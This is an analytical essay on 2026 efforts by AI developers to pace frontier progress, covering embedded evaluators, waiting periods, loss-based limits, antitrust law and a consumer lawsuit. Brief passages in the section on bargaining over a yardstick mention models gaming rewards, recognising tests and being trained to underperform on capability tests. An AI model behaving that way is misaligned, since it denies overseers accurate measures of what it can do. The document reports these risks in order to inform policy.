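Embedded evaluators are the part of the September plan that outsiders can most easily check. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

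The right to publish matters as much as access, because a rival learns nothing from an evaluator who cannot publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that was reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

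OpenAI followed on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The agreements gave less than the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. Von Arx said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

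Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the program plausibly met OpenAI's duties under the accord but fell short of Altman's pledge. He also welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to let evaluators in. The weak accord may have done some harm if it gave OpenAI an easier promise to keep than Altman's pledge.

METR now works inside two rival companies, so it could in principle tell each that the other had not started a large training run, without revealing technical secrets. That would come close to what the theory of hidden progress recommends, which is to disclose restraint and keep progress private. But both companies would have to let METR check the same things, and OpenAI's narrower terms suggest that they had not reached that point. Reuters also notes that experts question the evaluators' independence because the companies choose them.

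### A waiting period and a ceiling

Two rival plans appeared on November 30. In one of them, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation to Congress: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

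The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it stops the cycle of models helping to build their successors from accelerating out of control and gives people time to study the new model.

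The comparison is apt because a fixed wait slows a short development cycle proportionally more than a long one. Suppose each model helps build its successor and work on the successor stops during the wait. If a generation takes six months to build, a three-month wait stretches the cycle to nine months and cuts the pace by a third. If AI shortens the work to one month, the same wait makes the cycle four months and cuts the pace by three quarters. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models would continue to work on the successor.

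A law would also remove the need for conditional promises among American developers, because none of them would have to wait alone. Anthropic had already adopted a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it does not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety work.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented other developers with a plan for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI added that it had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety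 and security. It cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, which People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes as a way to keep careful developers from falling behind.

### Bargaining over a yardstick

A common limit needs a common measure. Pachocki's essay had proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next, its loss over N predictions is

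loss = −(1/N)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A better model has a lower loss. Pachocki gave figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct continuation rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

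Small steps on this scale have brought new abilities that nobody predicted. Pachocki expected more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wanted developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as finding a replacement for the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

Perplexity captures some of the progress that comes from using computing power more efficiently. A ceiling on computing power would miss that progress, though computing power is easier to count. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had each used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many of them far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

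Four days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and actions and can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

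| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the stronger model, while a limit at a capability score of 145 would have stopped o3 and permitted GPT-4.5. The choice of measure determines who has to stop, so arguing about it is a way of bargaining over the terms of a slowdown.

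The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic resembles the standoff in Fearon's model, in which each party holds out for the deal it prefers. OpenAI proposed a number it had tracked for years, measured on internal code that no other company can use for a test. Kaplan preferred a combination of capability scores, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor. Anthropic had already adopted the last two. Each company would find its own plan easier to follow, though this doesn't make either's arguments wrong.

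It is harder to say which company a limit on loss would favor. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's great progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from work done after pretraining, and it could try to do the same under a limit. But its pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so a limit would now hold it back more. Companies also measure loss on different data, so outsiders can't compare the two published curves to see which company would reach a limit first.

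Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. Under a limit, a developer would want its loss to look high instead of low. It might, for example, leave material similar to the test out of pretraining and teach the same skills later. Kaplan added that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek high scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell as pretrained models grew, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Larger models are also better at recognizing tests, which may partly explain the lower scores.

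A developer could also manipulate capability scores by training a model to do badly on the tests that determine its score. This is a good reason to pair any numerical measure with a review by evaluators who can see how the company trained the model.

The two positions were closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and had acknowledged that companies would be hard to compare and that his proposal neglected gains outside pretraining. Kaplan described publishing Anthropic's curve as "responding in kind", and both companies disclosed information that developers normally guard. But the curves showed progress, which is easier to publish than evidence of restraint and less reassuring. Each curve ended with unreleased models, so each company learned that the other had stronger models than those it had released.

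### What the companies did after September

Anthropic continued to release models. Tech Trenches dates the release of Claude Opus 5.5 to September 22, ten days after the first essay, and that of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to November 9, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic also had three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model was a marked improvement on Fable 5.2.

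Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic would also hold back general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

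Outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the work done during the delay, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides when it is ready. But Anthropic had told investors in its October share-sale prospectus that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, which makes the delay more believable. The prospectus also described the delay as a possible cost to investors, which fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic invented it to sell shares. METR's staff could also confirm the starting date if their terms allow it.

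Anthropic's lobbying lagged behind its essays. In September, the press obtained a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

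OpenAI's September pause ended in time for the company to release GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Pachocki's graph shows a steep fall in loss during 2026, which he attributed mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. That spending was meant to speed up progress, and it was doing so while he argued for limits. The pause had no visible effect on the year's trend, though it may have been sincere and costly.

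Google showed the least sign of slowing. It released four Gemini 4 models that fall, the last on November 18. According to Freedom Bunker, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Hassabis had promised no particular step in his endorsement. But Google signed the accord, which commits it to an outside auditor or evaluator.

Two of the three leading developers reported delays to particular projects, and both gave evaluators limited access. The releases and loss curves do not suggest a general slowdown. Either company could have delayed its own work without a promise from its rivals, so the delays are weak evidence of coordination. They could still help to start it, because in the pacing models a leader that waits gives its rival a reason to hold back later, if the rival can see that it waited.

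### Those outside, and the fear of China

The six signatories of the accord did not include Amazon, Microsoft, the French company Mistral or any Chinese developer. Mistral and Amazon both published open-weight models in the following ten weeks. Some politicians thought the companies' plans were far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

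The most common argument against any slowdown concerned China. On the day of Amodei's first essay, Sacks and other technology figures argued that slowing down would let adversaries without the same scruples catch up. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China seemed to be having similar doubts. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

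Amodei had already partly accepted the argument, writing that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. He estimated that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a 90-day wait for each generation of models delayed developers by the full 90 days, two generations would use up a six-month lead. This calculation is pessimistic because a developer can do other work while it waits, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, especially in pushing the frontier rather than following it.

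*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express reports that Amodei wanted to protect the lead through tighter controls on advanced chips, better protection against model theft and measures against distillation. These measures make a slowdown easier to defend in Washington but harder to accept in Beijing, because Chinese developers would be joining a slowdown whose proponents also wanted to restrict their chips. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

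The White House has decided to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The hotline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, but it could reduce the chance that one side mistakes the other's accident for an attack.

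## The law: competition rules and the charge of protecting incumbents

Developers that try to slow down together also risk breaking competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not oblige rivals to compete hard, so a developer may lawfully slow down because it expects its rivals to do the same. If the developers agree to slow down, they may owe damages even if they never wrote the agreement down. The law therefore permits tacit coordination but makes explicit agreement, the stronger form of restraint, legally risky. This risk is a serious handicap for an industry with a few leaders, because groups of four gained the most from talking in Fonseca and Normann's pricing experiment.

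### When parallel conduct becomes an agreement

Similar behavior is not enough to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out.

But courts can infer an agreement from a proposal and what follows it. In the 1930s, the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients, and the distributors largely complied. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found that this could amount to a conspiracy because each distributor knew the others had received the same proposal.

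A company can face legal action for inviting a rival to collude, even if the rival doesn't accept. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis's chief executive had used a call with investors to set out the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival.

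An AI executive who announces a delay to the company's next model therefore takes fairly little legal risk, but one who offers to slow down if rivals do the same is closer to proposing an agreement. In an assurance game, the conditional offer is more useful because rivals learn from it that the company would match their restraint.

### How courts judge an agreement

Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and dividing up markets, as illegal "per se". Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement existed, the defendants cannot excuse it by showing that it was harmless or well meant. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

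The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement, in which companies promise to slow down collectively, as a limit on output. Such a limit is illegal per se if it has no other purpose, and a safety justification would then be unlikely to make it lawful. The firm contrasts this with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, which is much easier to defend but does not slow the race to build more capable models.

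A safety justification may not help the developers much under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether less competition would be safer, because Congress had already chosen competition. Developers would do better to argue that their agreement improves the product, for example by giving customers models that have passed a common test. This argument works better for a shared testing standard than for a cap on capability.

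The US government has challenged an alleged agreement to slow technology before. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled without admitting to a conspiracy.

The table gives a rough guide to the legal risk of different kinds of conduct by AI developers in the United States.

| Conduct | Likely treatment |
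|---|---|
| Each developer slows down by its own decision | Lawful |
| Developers lobby together for a law | Generally protected, even if the law would hurt competitors |
| They share details of attacks and dangerous incidents | Rule of reason, low risk |
| They test one another's models | Rule of reason, low risk if they keep prices and plans out of it |
| They adopt a common safety standard for releases | Rule of reason, with more risk if it shuts out competitors |
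| They agree to cap training or delay releases | High risk, possibly illegal per se |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research partial protection from antitrust liability. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. The act also limits damages to the actual harm instead of the usual three times that amount. Joint safety testing could qualify, but the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, which probably include a joint pause.

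Felstead thinks even OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it could have broken the law. OpenAI could have stopped competing on its own, but assisting the other project would have required that project's consent, and therefore an agreement.

### Rewards for confessing

Competition authorities also give members of a secret cartel a reason to report it. Under the Justice Department's leniency policy, only the first company to report a cartel and cooperate escapes criminal prosecution. If that company also helps the cartel's victims with their civil claims, it pays only for the harm from its own sales, while each of the others can be liable for three times the harm the whole cartel caused.

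A hypothetical example shows how this changes the companies' incentives. Two companies have a secret pact worth 10 more to each of them than competing. There is a 20% chance that the authorities will discover it without a confession and fine each company 30. If both stay silent, each can expect 10 − (0.2 × 30) = 4. If only one confesses, it gets 0 and the other loses 30. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and loses 15 on average.

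Neither company would ever gain by confessing without leniency, but with it, a company should stay silent only if it is at least 79% sure that the other will. An otherwise stable pact becomes an assurance game that requires a lot of trust. A company already planning to cheat can also report the pact at the same time and avoid the fine.

This threat matters more if companies privately discuss prices or release dates during safety talks than if they publicly announce a slowdown, which leaves little to reveal. If companies hold back without discussing it with each other, they have nothing to confess.

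### The European position

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from restricting competition through agreements or "concerted practices", including those that limit technical development. It exempts agreements that promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2023 regulation, according to which joint research is likely to bring the most progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Joint testing by AI developers fits that description better than a joint pause in development.

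In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler received leniency for revealing the cartel and avoided a fine of about €727 million. The carmakers were holding back a technology that protects the public, whereas AI developers in a pacing agreement would hold back one they consider dangerous. That difference might help the developers qualify for the exemption, but they would have to prove in Europe that they qualify even if the United States gave them a waiver.

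### The lawsuit against four developers

On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, so subscribers get less for their money. They are asking for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

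As Stan describes the complaint, the consumers say that the companies made and confirmed their agreement in public, with Amodei's September essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. The complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the consumers trace the agreement to the July open letter, in which employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The consumers don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that any company may slow down on its own.

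The plaintiffs also cite the companies' legal caution as evidence against them. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver of competition law. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and Lehane then confirmed that talks had been under way for weeks. According to the complaint, asking about a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and going ahead without one shows intent. If courts accept this reasoning, developers will have a reason to stop asking publicly what the law allows.

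The public replies to a known proposal resemble the facts of *Interstate Circuit*, but they were vaguer than the distributors' conduct, and none named a limit. The consumers may also struggle to show harm, because the companies kept releasing stronger models during that fall. The consumers would need to show only a threat of harm to get a court order against the companies.

The court has so far dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and invoked arbitration, which the users opposed in late October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). The judge refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, November 16, 2026). That ruling does not settle whether the four companies made an agreement.

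### Do developers need a waiver?

Amodei and Lehane were mostly discussing different conduct, so they disagree less than it seems. Lehane defended safety cooperation that had already begun. Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress, and called some of the coordination this would take "legally challenging".

American lawyers generally distinguish collaboration on safety from agreements to slow development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and pointed to a 2014 statement in which the agencies reassured companies that share technical details of cyberattacks. But Mondaq notes that the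 statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint testing lawful but calls the rule of reason a weak basis for a pact to slow innovation.

Uncertainty can deter even lawful cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests that fear of the regulators may have been the reason. He proposes several remedies:

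- Congress could amend the research act to allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. The limits would be temporary, public and open to review.
- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about frontier AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The agencies could restore and update their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and add safe harbors for safety research.
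- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

Only the first remedy would clearly cover a joint slowdown. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is closer to the second, since it would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from their systems. Its supporters had added it to the annual defense bill by mid-September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

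Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One said that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it when technology changes, whereas Congress might write a rule that soon goes out of date.

That flexibility makes guidance less useful to developers, because guidance describes only how the agencies intend to act. It does not bind private plaintiffs and would not have prevented *Buist v. Anthropic*. The White House accord has the same weakness, because it gave no immunity to the companies it brought together, which were already defendants.

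### The charge of regulatory capture

If developers cannot agree to slow down without legal risk, they can ask the government to require it. American law protects such requests even when their purpose is to hurt competitors. In a 1961 case brought by truckers, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid railroads from running a joint publicity campaign for laws that would restrict trucking. Lobbying is therefore one of the few ways for rivals to work together openly against entrants.

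George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit, and that one with enough political power will use it to control entry. A few companies that each gain a lot from a rule have more reason to organize than millions of customers who each lose a little. In one test, he found that the weight limits American states set for trucks in the 1930s tended to be stricter where railroads hauled freight over short distances and so faced more competition from trucks.

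In September, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that the AI companies were "asking for barriers to entry", which sounded to him like "moat digging", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. David Sacks had already said that the campaign for pacing was a bid for regulatory capture unless the companies slowed down first. But Ferguson dissented when the FTC withdrew its guidelines on collaboration, so he may accept guidance while opposing an exemption.

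Other critics point to the cost of compliance. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford the rules Amodei wants, and says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. No law requires a company to spend that much, but $200 million a year would use up about a quarter of what the average neolab has raised in total.

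The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the proposals to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. It objects particularly to a federal power to block models that fail safety tests, arguing that this would restrict open models. Open-weight publishers could well find such tests harder to pass, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. The added difficulty would protect incumbents' sales, but it would also reflect a real difference in risk.

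### Rules that bind the incumbents too

Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture. One reply is that the rules would bind his own company. For example, a waiting period before a much stronger model can be used to help build its successor would most restrict the developers that have such models. Another reply comes from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms gain from common rules because rivalry forces them to take risks they would rather avoid.

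The first reply is weaker than it sounds, because a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. In the earlier example, three incumbents earn 30 each, or 22.5 each if a fourth developer enters. If the newcomer would also earn 22.5 and entry costs it 20, it gains 2.5 by entering. A rule that costs every developer 5 would turn that gain into a loss of 2.5, so the newcomer would stay out. Each incumbent would then earn 30 − 5 = 25, which is 2.5 more than the 22.5 it would earn without the rule.

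If the rule exempts newcomers, the fourth developer enters and each incumbent earns 22.5 − 5 = 17.5. An incumbent that still supports the rule must value something besides keeping newcomers out, such as safety or relief from the race. Who pays and who is exempt is therefore better evidence of incumbents' motives than what their executives say.

| Part of the rule | Fits protection of incumbents better | Fits restraint of the race better |
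|---|---|---|
| Cost | The same for every developer | Rises with the capability of the model |
| Small developers | Covered from their first model | Exempt until they approach the frontier |
| Models already on sale | Exempt | Face the same tests as new ones |
| Evaluators | Incumbents choose them | An independent body chooses them |
| Open-weight models | Banned as a class | Blocked only if tests show a serious danger |

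California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies its heaviest duties only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the law even though it exempts most newcomers from those duties. This is weak evidence against the charge that incumbents support regulation to protect themselves from competition, because the law mainly required Anthropic to publish safety plans and reports of a kind it already produced. Support for a burdensome new limit with a similar exemption would be stronger evidence.

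Exemptions also weaken safety rules. A newcomer with little revenue can still train a dangerous model if it has rich investors, so a threshold based on revenue could miss it. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss efficiently trained models, including most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. A threshold based on tested capability would be more accurate, but someone has to pay for the tests before anyone knows whether the rule applies.

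### Binding an entrant that never agreed

A private agreement binds only the companies that make it. If three developers promise to wait 90 days between model generations, a fourth can use those days to catch up. The three would also struggle to punish the fourth lawfully, because a joint refusal to sell it computing power or access to models could itself be a boycott that violates the Sherman Act.

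A law applies to the fourth developer whether or not it consents. Amodei gave this as a reason for preferring regulation, which "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Regulation also covers companies that do not yet exist, so the incumbents need not renegotiate each time one appears. The main competition problem also disappears, because a developer that waits when a statute requires it is obeying the law rather than carrying out a private agreement.

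| | Private agreement | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant in the same country | Free to ignore it | Bound |
| Entrant abroad | Free to ignore it | Bound mainly when it does business in the country |
| Risk under competition law | High if it limits output or pace | Low for companies that only comply |
| Speed | Days or weeks | Often years |
| Main danger to the public | A cartel | Rules that protect incumbents |

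A country's laws reach roughly as far as its market. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, wherever the companies are based. A foreign developer can avoid these duties by staying out of that market. The United States could forbid American cloud companies to host an untested Chinese model, but it could not stop the developer from training the model in China or erase copies that people had already downloaded.
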